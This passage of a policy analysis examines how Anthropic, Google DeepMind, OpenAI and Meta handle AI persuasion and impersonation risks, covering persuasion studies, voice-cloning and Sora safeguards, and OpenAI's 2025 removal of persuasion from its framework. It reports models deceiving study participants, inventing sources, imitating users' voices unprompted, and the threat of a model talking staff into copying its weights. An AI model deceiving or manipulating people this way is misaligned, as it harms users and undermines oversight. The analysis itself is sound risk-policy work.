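A slow shift in public opinion would probably fail the last of these criteria. It might also fail on simulation, because nobody can swing a real election as a test. The long history of propaganda isn't much of an obstacle, because a familiar activity can count as new under Meta's rules if it becomes far cheaper.

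Meta counted automated long-con scams as a cyber risk, so a model that was good at scamming people and little else could in principle cross one of its thresholds if it made large enough losses possible. The same model would not have crossed any of the general thresholds at Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

### How Anthropic and Google measured persuasion

Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* in April 2024, six months before the footnote. They chose 28 topics on which few people have firm opinions, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim for and against each. For each claim, three people each wrote an argument of about 250 words, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. Anthropic's models wrote arguments of the same length. Other participants rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7, read one of the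 arguments and rated the claim again. The study had 3,832 participants.

The human arguments shifted opinion most, but their lead over those of Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model at the time, was not statistically significant. Among both small and large models, each generation was more persuasive than the last. As a check, the researchers showed people arguments against plain facts, such as the freezing point of water. Hardly any of them changed their minds, so the shifts on the real topics weren't just noise or a wish to please.

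This is better evidence of persuasion than OpenAI's ChangeMyView test, because the readers reported their own views instead of guessing what might convince someone else. But the effects were small, and most readers' views either didn't change or shifted by one point. The human writers weren't experts, and nobody checked whether anyone's behaviour changed or whether the new opinions lasted.

The headline comparison may also understate what the model could do, because Durmus and colleagues averaged the results of four prompts, while a swindler would use only the best one. The most persuasive prompt overall allowed the model to invent facts and sources.

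Google had already listed persuasion and deception, along with weapons and hacking, as "dangerous capabilities" in its technical report *Gemini* (2023), published that December. It defined these as capabilities that could enable large-scale harm. Participants talked one-to-one with Gemini Pro or Ultra, and the models sometimes deceived or influenced them, but Google described the overall results as mixed.

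*Gemma 2* (2024), the report on a family of models whose weights Google made public, gives more detail. Google recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and tested several ways the models might influence them. In one test, Charm Offensive, 100 people talked to a model and judged whether it had human traits such as being funny. The test measured rapport, which Google considered a key part of persuasion. The larger Gemma 2 model did better than the Gemini 1.0 models.

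Hidden Agenda tested deception. Participants thought they were using an ordinary chatbot to learn something, while the model tried to get them to take a particular action. Google reported that every model succeeded with some people. Gemini 1.0 Pro's success rates were 43%, 4% and 4% on three measures, and Gemma 2 did not differ significantly from the Gemini models. Google thought people complied partly because they trusted a study on Prolific. That seems likely, but people who deceive others in real life also look for settings where they will be trusted.

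In Web of Lies, a persuader tried to change participants' beliefs about the answers to questions. Gemma 2 was significantly worse than human persuaders at convincing people of wrong answers. The human results were imprecise, with average shifts of 20% in one direction and 23% in the other, and margins of error of 13 and 14 points. With only 100 participants, the experiment could detect a large difference between people and models but not a moderate one.

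Hidden Agenda measured what people did, an approach OpenAI had suggested in its 2023 scorecard but rarely tried. Google had no persuasion threshold, but it was running some of the tests OpenAI needed for its own. The results had no formal consequences at Google. That lack of consequences mattered more for Gemma 2 than for Gemini, because a company can restrict a model on its own servers if people misuse it but can't recall weights already downloaded.

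### Reasons for having no threshold

Anthropic gave one explicit reason for not yet setting a persuasion threshold, that the capability wasn't well enough understood. This reason has some merit, because waiting is better than adopting a standard that can't be tested. OpenAI had set levels early, and nobody could test its High threshold, "country-wide change agent".

But similar uncertainty didn't stop Anthropic or Google from setting other thresholds. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for CBRN weapons, but it set a broad one and kept a confidential list of the abilities that worried it. Google wrote in 2025 that it wasn't clear how far its CCLs would translate into real harm.

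Persuasion was also hard to measure. Durmus and colleagues tried to replace human readers with models, but the models' scores did not correlate well with people's judgements. Every serious test of persuasion therefore needed many human participants. The poor correlation is also a reason to distrust the results of OpenAI's games in which GPT-4o played the victim. Anthropic planned a full assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of other improvements had accumulated, so it would have to recruit participants repeatedly. Even with human participants, a test based on short written arguments can't measure the effect of months of conversation.

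But better tests were possible. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* reports a later experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid human persuaders each tried in live conversation to steer quiz takers towards right or wrong answers. The model got more people to comply in both cases. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* describes another controlled experiment, in which participants held short debates, some against opponents who had personal data about them. Neither design can certify that a model is safe, but a developer could have used either to find out whether its model was more persuasive than ordinary people. The difficulty of measuring persuasion in 2024 is a fair reason for not setting a numerical threshold, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic and Google made no promise in their frameworks to keep testing.

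Developers may also have left persuasion out of their thresholds because it harms people only indirectly. Anthropic's 2023 policy and Meta's criteria both suggest this reasoning. It is reasonable for gradual political influence, because a developer would struggle to identify which deaths or losses its model had caused.

Yet the thresholds for AI research also address indirect harm. A better training algorithm doesn't hurt anyone directly, but Anthropic and Google worried about what more powerful AI systems might do. In 2025, Google recommended stronger protection against theft for models that reached its AI research thresholds than for models that reached its weapons or cyber ones. Persuasion can also contribute to other dangers, for example when an attacker talks an engineer into giving up a password. Google wrote in *Gemma 2* that persuasion "can enable and worsen many other kinds of risks".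 The difference is probably one of scale, since automated AI research could lead quickly to every other danger in the framework, while persuasion is useful in only some attacks.

The test results may have reassured both companies, since Claude 3 Opus only matched amateur writers and Gemma 2 lied less convincingly than people did. The results are good evidence that no model had crossed a sensible persuasion threshold by 2024, but a weak reason not to set one. Anthropic set a threshold for AI research even though no model was close to replacing one of its researchers in 2024, and its own study had found that persuasiveness was rising with each model generation.

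The best reason for leaving persuasion out is that a threshold is meant to trigger safeguards, and the usual safeguards can't easily tell a scammer's request from a charity's. Under Anthropic's ASL-3 rules, testers try to extract information that would greatly help someone cause a catastrophe. An expert can judge the danger of instructions for growing a pathogen by reading them, but would learn much less from reading a persuasive letter. Google acknowledged in 2024 that misuse of some capabilities would be harder to distinguish from beneficial use than misuse of others. Anthropic was considering restricting access to models with advanced cyber skills, but the same limit on persuasive models would shut out most customers. None of the three companies gave this reason.

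## Impersonation is handled by product rules from 2024

While no framework had a threshold for impersonation, developers were already addressing it through product rules. They required customers to accept terms of use, filtered model outputs, limited who could use certain features, and suspended accounts. These rules apply regardless of a model's capability test scores. Most of the early cases come from OpenAI because it built a voice cloner, a talking chatbot and a video app within three years.

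### Voice Engine, March 2024

Voice Engine is a model that reads text aloud in a close copy of a person's voice, using a single 15-second recording. OpenAI developed it in late 2022 and used it for the preset voices in its own products. About a year later, the company began letting a few partners test it privately. Doctors at Lifespan, an American health system, used it to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, with a sample from a video she had recorded for a school project.

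In March 2024 OpenAI previewed the model without releasing it widely. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) sets out the rules for partners, who needed the speaker's explicit and informed consent, had to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, and couldn't let their own users create voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio so that it could trace recordings back to the model, and monitored how partners used the model.

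OpenAI also described two safeguards that it thought any wide release would need, neither of which was part of the preview. One was a check that the speaker was knowingly adding their voice to the service. The other was a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. The consent check would also protect people who are not prominent.

OpenAI withheld Voice Engine because people might misuse it, which is the kind of decision a capability threshold is supposed to produce. It gave the model no risk rating in the announcement, although it had published its Preparedness Framework three months earlier. It based the decision on its general approach to safety and its voluntary commitments, and said it would decide later whether to deploy the technology at scale. A company that decides this way can change its mind without showing that any test result has changed.

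### GPT-4o's voice, August 2024

OpenAI could withhold Voice Engine because it was a separate model. GPT-4o had a similar ability built in, since it processes and generates audio directly and can imitate a voice from a short clip. OpenAI warned that this ability could increase fraud through impersonation, and called the risks very similar to those of Voice Engine.

In testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. The Decoder's *GPT-4o's unexpected party trick* describes one example, in which the model shouted "No!" and then continued in a voice similar to the user's.

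OpenAI's main safeguard was to allow GPT-4o to use only preset voices, which OpenAI had made with voice actors. It trained the model on examples in which the correct reply was always in the chosen voice. It also built a separate classifier that checks the audio while the model is speaking and stops the output if the voice doesn't match the chosen one.

In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the preset voice, in English and in other languages. Its precision was 0.96 in English, so about one in 25 of its alarms was false, and 0.95 in other languages. The test clips included other preset voices, various human voices, and cases where the model had copied a voice from the prompt.

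This is a very good result for a filter, and more exact than any developer had published about persuasion. But it comes from OpenAI's own test set, and OpenAI didn't give the number of clips. It also measures only the safeguard. OpenAI published no test of how often GPT-4o's copy of a voice would fool someone who knew the speaker, which is the ability that matters for impersonation.

OpenAI listed voice imitation among "observed safety challenges" such as copyrighted music and erotic speech, which it reported separately from its Preparedness Framework evaluations. The voice study behind GPT-4o's persuasion rating measured shifts in political opinion, not whether the model could copy someone's voice. Voice imitation therefore never received a rating from Low to Critical. Even if the classifier had caught only half of the copied voices, no threshold in the framework would have required OpenAI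 to withhold the model.

It also meant that OpenAI never had to rate the ability as it was before safeguards. Such a rating would have recorded how strong the ability was. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about AI, concluded from OpenAI's account that the underlying model could evidently produce almost any voice, and that the company had restricted this.

### Sora and Sora 2

OpenAI came closest to treating impersonation as a matter for its safety framework in December 2024, when it released its first video generator, Sora. The *Sora System Card* (2024) lists impersonation among the ways realistic video could pose a persuasion risk, a category the framework still tracked at the time.

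OpenAI went straight to safeguards for Sora when the next step should have been a rating. It filtered requests for well-known people, removed public figures' names from prompts, marked videos so that others could trace their origin, and let only some users upload pictures of real people. It didn't publish a persuasion level for Sora or a test of whether viewers mistook its videos for real footage. OpenAI reported that its filter for deceptive election videos caught 98% of violations in a test of about 500 synthetic prompts, but it gave no figure for its filter against misuse of a person's likeness.

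Sora 2 followed on 30 September 2025, with more realistic video, matching sound and a social app. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework by then, and its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) contains no framework ratings. The company relied on consent, letting users add their own face and voice through a feature called a cameo and control how others used them. Sora 2 was supposed to block depictions of all other real people. OpenAI also refused text prompts for videos of public figures, restricted uploads of photorealistic people, and put a moving watermark on downloaded videos.

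OpenAI tested these filters with thousands of prompts designed to get around them, and published the results for six categories of content. The filters blocked between 95.1% and 99.7% of the unsafe videos, depending on the category, including 98.4% in the category for sexual content that used a person's likeness. No category covered otherwise harmless videos of real people who hadn't agreed to appear in them.

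MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that Sora users made deepfakes of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, and that the families of Robin Williams, George Carlin and Martin Luther King Jr. also objected to how people were using Sora. Cranston took the matter to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Its president said actors faced "massive misappropriation" of their identities, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

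On 20 October, twenty days after the launch, OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, the union and several talent agencies. It promised stronger protections and said that performers and other individuals would have "the right to determine how and whether they can be simulated". The other signatories also backed the NO FAKES Act, a proposed American law against unauthorised digital replicas, as described in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent*.

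The promise added little to the rule OpenAI had announced at launch. Cranston hadn't opted in, so Sora 2 should already have blocked his likeness. The filters had failed to enforce a sound rule, and OpenAI had published nothing that would have let an outsider predict how often they would fail.

The rule was less clear about the dead, who can't opt in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback* reports that OpenAI still saw "strong free speech interests" in letting people depict historical figures. But it paused videos of King and let estates ask for removal or blocking, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Tightens Sora 2 Likeness Controls, Joins SAG-AFTRA on Opt-In Protocol*. By that account, a family had to notice the videos and complain before it got any protection.

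Five months after the joint statement, OpenAI relaxed its rules on uploads. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), published on 23 March, let users make videos from photographs of friends and relatives if they first attested that everyone pictured had consented. The person depicted in a cameo sets up the likeness and can withdraw it, but an attestation comes only from the uploader, who could falsely attest to consent. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos and watermarked all those that users shared. It closed Sora on 26 April, so the looser rule was in use for only about five weeks.

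### What the usage policies ban

Usage policies apply across a company's products and outlast any one of them. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November 2026, prohibit using a person's likeness, including photorealistic images and voices, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". They also ban "impersonation" in a separate list of deceptive uses, but don't define it.

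OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain stricter rules for particular features. Prompt-to-Voice lets business customers create synthetic voices from written prompts. These customers must get a person's express consent before reproducing that person's voice, and must disclose that the speech is AI-generated. Using OpenAI's image and video features to reproduce a person's likeness also requires express consent.

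Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits impersonating real individuals to "falsely attribute content" or mislead audiences about its origin, but exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. It also bans content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate or election official, and tools for impersonation at scale. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which tracks changes to the company's terms, lists the latest version as effective 12 November 2026. An older clause, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, covered convincing people that they were talking to a human, which is different from impersonating a specific person.

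Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) contains the oldest of the three rules. It bans impersonating an individual, living or dead, "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm.

All three policies seem to cover a text model that writes as a particular person. Anthropic's is the clearest, because an email can be falsely attributed just as a video can. Google doesn't limit its ban to any medium. OpenAI's one-word ban presumably includes text, but it is unclear whether a writing style counts as a "likeness".

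None of these bans requires consent to imitate someone's writing style. Anthropic's and Google's rules depend on whether the audience knows the text is an imitation. A student may ask for a speech on school dinners in Churchill's style, but may not present it as a newly discovered manuscript. This seems sensible, since a consent requirement would prohibit most literary parody.

Enforcing the rule is much harder for text than for speech. OpenAI's voice classifier could compare audio with a short list of approved voices, but no such list exists for prose. A thief's request for a letter to a tenant may also be identical to one from the tenant's real landlord.

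People who are impersonated in text have few remedies. Google lets people report fake images and videos of themselves made with its Gemini app. They take a selfie to prove their identity, an automated system checks that Google's AI made the file, and Google may then restrict the account responsible. Google doesn't accept audio files and has no equivalent form for a forged letter.

### Product rules compared with thresholds

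The table sets product rules beside thresholds of the kind OpenAI adopted in 2023.

| | Product rule | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Something a user requests, makes or publishes | A test result for the model, ideally before release |
| Who decides | Filters and enforcement staff, case by case; the company can grant exceptions | An internal safety panel recommends a rating, company leaders decide, and the board can overrule them |
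| What evidence the company publishes | Sometimes a filter's success rate, often nothing | A rating for the model and the test results behind it |
| What happens if safeguards fail | The company blocks the content, suspends the user or adjusts the filter | The company holds the model back until its safeguards are good enough |

The last row mattered in practice for Sora 2. OpenAI kept the app running while it repaired the filters, so the delay harmed the people whose likenesses users had taken. The old persuasion threshold probably wouldn't have held Sora 2 back, though, because a video of Cranston that only amuses people is far below the High threshold.

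Product rules can take account of consent, which is a good argument for them. The doctors who restored their patient's voice used the same capability as a thief who clones a landlord's. A threshold based on that capability would treat both users alike, while a consent rule allows what the doctors did and forbids what the thief did. Product rules can also change quickly when people find a new kind of abuse. Twenty days is fast for a company's safety policy, although it is slow for someone watching fakes of himself spread.

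Voice impersonation may also be fairly easy to prevent in models that run on a developer's own servers, which by Karnofsky's standard weakens the case for a threshold. A chatbot with a few fixed voices is almost as useful as one that can copy anyone's voice, so OpenAI lost very little by blocking other voices.

A company can change its product rules whenever it likes, which is the usual complaint about them. OpenAI's change log shows fourteen revisions of its usage policies since February 2021, and the relaxed upload rule for Sora shows that a company can weaken a protection without publishing new evidence that this is safe. The complaint is only partly fair, since a company can also change its voluntary framework, as OpenAI did when it removed persuasion from its own. However, changes to a framework are public, while a company can make a filter less sensitive without telling anyone.

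More seriously, product rules rely heavily on complaints about earlier abuse, so they do little to stop an impostor who needs to succeed only once.

Product rules have almost no effect once outsiders have the weights. GPT-4o's classifier is separate from the model, so someone running a copy of the model could leave it out. They could also retrain the model to use voices other than the presets, and OpenAI would have no account to suspend. A threshold can help only before that point, while the developer is still deciding whether to publish the weights or how well to guard them. Because OpenAI never rated voice imitation, GPT-4o's ability to copy a voice could not trigger the extra security that came with a High rating.

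## OpenAI removes persuasion from its framework in April 2025

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI published a second version of its Preparedness Framework, which removed the persuasion category. Goldman and Kahn reported that the company would stop checking before release whether a model could persuade or manipulate people, and would instead rely on its terms of service and on watching how customers used the model.

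### What version 2 tracks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three Tracked Categories, areas in which the company tests every covered model. OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium ratings, which it said had played no operational part, and kept High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and needs safeguards even during development.

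| Tracked Category | High threshold | What OpenAI must have in place |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known threats | Security against theft; safeguards against misuse before release |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use |
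| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security against theft |

The Critical threshold for self-improvement is fully automated AI research. A model reaches it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would take four weeks at that pace. If a model reached the threshold, OpenAI would halt development until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

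A model that was highly persuasive but poor at programming would cross none of these thresholds. If persuasion isn't a narrow skill and the model is also a capable researcher, it might reach High for self-improvement. But that rating only requires OpenAI to protect the weights from theft, which doesn't prevent a customer from using the model to manipulate people.

For an ability to become a Tracked Category, the risk it creates has to meet five criteria:

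- plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the ability to severe harm;
- measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm;
- severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars;
- net new: without frontier AI, people can't already bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using tools such as those of 2021;
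- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI based these criteria partly on Meta's framework. OpenAI requires a test that closely tracks the harm, which is stricter than Meta's requirement that it be able to simulate just one step on the path to the harm.

Capabilities that don't meet the criteria but might cause or contribute to severe harm can become Research Categories. OpenAI named five: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. For each, it promised to work out how the harm might happen, develop better tests, and publish summaries of its findings where feasible.

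Persuasion is on neither list. Social engineering appears once, in brackets, in the definition of long-range autonomy, as something a model might need to do during a long operation such as a cyberattack "without being directed by a human". That covers a model that calls a help desk for a password during its own attack, but not a human attacker who asks a model what to say to the help desk, which is the kind of help Kokotajlo had in mind with his coach.

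### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI devoted one paragraph to the removal. It said that it already banned the use of its products to manipulate political views, was still studying how persuasive its models were and how users bonded with them, and investigated misuse. It thought many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. Its examples of its own contribution were its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, a group that develops standards for recording where digital content comes from, and its support for Florida and California laws on the same subject. Finally, it wrote that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

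The examples suit impersonation better than persuasion. Labeling a video as synthetic helps people who might otherwise think it is real, but a label does little to counter persuasive arguments from a chatbot that everybody already knows is a chatbot.

OpenAI didn't say which criteria persuasion fails. The same sentence mentions the definition of severe harm, which suggests that persuasion fails on severity. But OpenAI used nearly the same definition in 2023, when it gave persuasion four risk levels. Either the company had come to expect less harm from persuasion, or persuasion failed one of the other criteria.

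### Persuasion and the five criteria

The plausibility criterion is easy to meet. OpenAI itself had described two paths to harm in 2023, one through elections and one through the control of whole nations. A shorter path would be for a model to persuade one well-placed person, such as a technician who could mail a dangerous sample. Evidence that voters are hard to persuade makes the election path less likely, but the criterion requires only that a plausible path exist.

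Measurability is the criterion that persuasion meets least well. OpenAI's tests of the o1 models relied on strangers' ratings and on games against GPT-4o, and neither closely tracks the potential for catastrophe. Studies that measure real changes of opinion are better, though nobody knows how to turn a small shift on a questionnaire into a probability of severe harm. OpenAI may also have had a practical motive that it didn't mention. It was releasing models more often and wanted automated tests that could keep up, but a decent persuasion study needs hundreds or thousands of human participants.

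Severity depends on what counts as damage. Many people would call it a disaster if a chatbot decided a national election, but it would meet OpenAI's definition only if deaths or enormous financial losses followed. Losses from fraud are easier to add up. At $10,000 a victim, fraudsters would need to defraud 20 million people to take $200 billion, and banks would surely react before then. A model at the old Critical level could do severe harm more directly, because it could get almost anybody to act against their own interest, including the people who run armies and central banks.

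Persuasion could count as "net new" despite the long history of propaganda and swindling, because the criterion, like Meta's, allows for changes in a harm's scale, its cost and who can cause it. OpenAI's High threshold for biology relies on the same allowance. It concerns *known* threats, and the change would be that novices could make them. By the same reasoning, persuasion would qualify if a few people with a model could do what used to take a government and thousands of staff.

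Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion was the only technical ground for leaving persuasion out. He accepted its purpose, since harms that people can fix after they start don't need the same advance preparation. But he argued that persuasion could prevent people from fixing the harm. People persuaded by a model may not want to stop it, and a sufficiently persuasive model could convince them that it isn't very persuasive.

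This argument is good for a Critical model but weaker for one that is only as persuasive as a skilled politician, because rivals, journalists and relatives would still be talking to the same people. Even so, OpenAI applied the irremediability criterion leniently to AI self-improvement, which it tracked as a "potentially irremediable" risk with hard-to-predict consequences. If potentially irremediable harm is enough for a risk to be tracked, highly effective mass manipulation arguably qualifies too.

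A category has to meet all five criteria, so OpenAI had a respectable case for excluding persuasion at the High level. The tests were poor, and most of the harm would be slow, repairable or hard to express in deaths and dollars. The case is much weaker at the Critical level, where measurement is the only serious problem.

### Impersonation and the five criteria

OpenAI didn't mention impersonation in version 2 of its framework, so there is no official assessment of it to dispute. The results for impersonation differ from those for persuasion.

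There are plausible paths, most of which involve a single deception, such as a false order in a commander's voice or a fake video of a finance minister announcing that a large bank has failed. These deceptions don't always require a frontier model. Voice Engine was a separate model built for speech, and a rule that governs only a company's most advanced general models may not cover the tool an impostor would use.

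Impersonation is easier to measure than persuasion. A tester can play real and cloned recordings to the speaker's colleagues and count how often they mistake a clone for the real voice. The result wouldn't show whether they would open a valve on the cloned voice's orders without calling back to check, but it measures something closer to the danger than a score for essay writing does.

Severity is the main difficulty. Ordinary impersonation fraud consists of many separate thefts, and Karnofsky's argument about banks applies to it. One false order might do enormous damage, but only if an institution lets a single voice or message trigger an irreversible action. The sensible remedy in that case is probably to change the institution's procedure.

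Forgery and mimicry are as old as propaganda, but impersonation by AI is arguably "net new" in scale, since nobody in 2021 could have hired a skilled mimic for each of a million phone calls. Its harm is also more plausibly instantaneous than that of persuasion. The tenant's rent is gone within minutes of her bank transfer, and a soldier may carry out a false order before anyone checks it.

Impersonation probably fails the severity criterion, except perhaps when a single deception is catastrophic. Persuasion's biggest problem is that it is hard to measure. OpenAI could have given a different reason for excluding each, and bringing them back would require different research for each.

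### Why persuasion didn't become a Research Category

The second list, Research Categories, is for abilities that fail the five criteria, so failing them doesn't explain why persuasion is missing from it. According to OpenAI, the list covers abilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, and abilities that do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards OpenAI relies on elsewhere.

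Persuasion seems to fit both descriptions. It is hard to measure, and a model that could talk an employee into copying its weights would defeat the security that every High threshold requires. In 2023, OpenAI proposed a test of almost exactly this ability. Researchers can study persuasion if they have volunteers and money. OpenAI made nuclear weapons a Research Category even though it said that nobody can fully study the subject without access to classified information.

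The framework covers two parts of persuasion, which OpenAI might argue are the dangerous ones. Social engineering comes under long-range autonomy, and deceiving the people who oversee a model comes under undermining safeguards. Both categories, however, concern a model acting on its own. OpenAI also promised to keep studying persuasion outside the framework, but it set no procedure for bringing a worrying result back into it. For a Research Category, by contrast, the Safety Advisory Group receives the results of periodic reviews and considers whether to recommend changes to the framework.

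OpenAI's choice not to list persuasion as a research category is the hardest part of the decision to defend, because listing it would have taken little work and wouldn't have delayed any release.

### Critics and supporters of the removal

Mowshowitz had praised the first framework for including persuasion, and he was "definitely not okay" with losing it. Besides his point about irremediable harm, he argued that society can't be expected to cope with a model at the old High or Critical level, and that a preparedness framework is supposed to track risks long before they become problems. The best reply is that no model was anywhere near those levels, and that OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year and could restore the category. But a company that has stopped testing for persuasion will have trouble noticing when to restore the category.

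Several people quoted by Goldman and Kahn also objected. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, called the framework an example of the industry's "hubris". She said persuasion might be existentially dangerous to particular people, such as children, people who know little about AI, or people living under authoritarian governments. OpenAI could fairly answer that the framework is for catastrophes, and that rules about how a product treats children protect them better than a threshold based on the average adult. Such rules are less help to people in an authoritarian state, because their government may be the customer.

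Oren Etzioni, the founder of an organisation that fights manipulated media, thought the downgrade was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. He wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue. OpenAI's results cast some doubt on the trend, since o1 was no better than GPT-4o at writing political posts. The persuasion category had never stopped a release, but dropping it removed a possible obstacle to later products. Etzioni's suspicion about revenue therefore isn't absurd, though there is no direct evidence for it.

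Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on them. Persuasion fits that description because it was one of the first categories in which OpenAI's models reached Medium. In OpenAI's defence, Medium was still very far below High.

Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, was more neutral. He thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules, and that it was not yet clear how this would work in politics.

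Goldman and Kahn also spoke to an AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named and defended the decision. He thought it was reasonable to handle disinformation through terms of service, because persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and is a vaguer, more ambivalent risk than help with a weapon. He was right about the difficulty, but terms of service can be enforced only against misuse that somebody has noticed, and private persuasion is easy to miss.

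*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a generally critical review, supports the removal in a footnote. Its author was not very worried about models changing people's views, which OpenAI had concentrated on, but was somewhat worried about manipulation and deception. A narrower category for manipulation and deception would have answered several of the objections. It could have excluded honest argument, however effective, and focused on tricks that people would resent if they found out.

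### Complaints about other changes

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected in Goldman and Kahn that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models given further training for a purpose. He accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though his complaint wasn't about persuasion and he was happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework. Under the framework, a fine-tuned version of a model below High ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its abilities have increased significantly. This exception doesn't help with persuasion, since a version tuned to be a more beguiling companion would show no increase in any category that OpenAI tracks.

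Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the AI critic Gary Marcus both warned of a race to the bottom. Marcus was responding to a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are reasonable on paper, though OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

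Mowshowitz also wanted autonomy and self-replication to remain fully tracked, whereas OpenAI considered its account of those threats too immature for that. He regretted the loss of "unknown unknowns", a heading in the first framework for dangers nobody had yet identified. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* takes the opposite view, that the heading never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. A company can't test for dangers it hasn't thought of, but it can keep looking for them, and OpenAI's main opportunity to do so is now its annual review.

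### The Model Spec

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would now handle persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The version of 12 February 2025, which the new framework cited, gave certain rules "platform" authority, so that neither users nor the businesses building on the models could override them (OpenAI, 2025). Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a ban on facilitating "the targeted manipulation of political views" among these rules. The ban does not cover non-political manipulation, such as gradually talking someone into a fraudulent investment. In that case, the model would have to recognise the fraud and refuse on other grounds.

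In the edition of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it would not allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. This promise was broader because it was not limited to politics.

OpenAI reorganised the document on 29 October 2026 around five values, which Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm reduction, honesty and transparency, respect for human agency, and care. The new text includes principles meant to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the red lines stayed the same.

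In one new example that bears directly on persuasion, a user who has mentioned being a committed Democrat later asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should report what supporters and critics of the decision think, without slanting its answer to please the user. Users can still ask openly for a particular point of view. This rule is sensible for a system that talks to so many people, because a slant nobody asked for is hard to notice.

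OpenAI's models don't always meet these aims. CNA reports that OpenAI admits its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an audit in which AI models judged whether other models' answers followed their developers' published rules. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released without a safety report in the same week as the new framework, scored 79% on average against the Model Spec, but lower on avoiding political manipulation. Because AI judges can make mistakes, the exact score matters less than the weakness on political manipulation, which is covered by the rule OpenAI had offered in place of the persuasion category.

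A model that always refuses to manipulate people may still be extremely good at manipulation, so even perfect obedience wouldn't substitute for a capability test.

### The campaigning ban

In April 2025 OpenAI's policies prohibited the use of its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. A ban of this kind applies according to a text's purpose, regardless of how persuasive the text is. It covers a dull leaflet for a council candidate but not a highly persuasive letter urging someone to cut off their family. It is also easy to evade, since a campaigner can ask for a friendly note to a neighbour about the state of the local schools and add the candidate's name by hand. However, a company can apply the ban without first working out how to measure persuasion.

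### Threat reports

OpenAI has published reports on misuse of its models since February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

The reports cover fraud as well as politics. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, includes case studies of romance scams and covert influence operations. According to The News International's account of the report, *‘From dating scams to fake lawyers’*, one group used ChatGPT to promote a fake dating service to Indonesian men and probably defrauded hundreds of them a month. Others impersonated real attorneys and American law enforcement to target fraud victims. The old persuasion category did not address this sort of harm at its Medium level, but in these cases OpenAI's investigators found it and banned the accounts.

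Two OpenAI reports in the summer of 2026 dealt with politics. In June, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. In August, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts promoting a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

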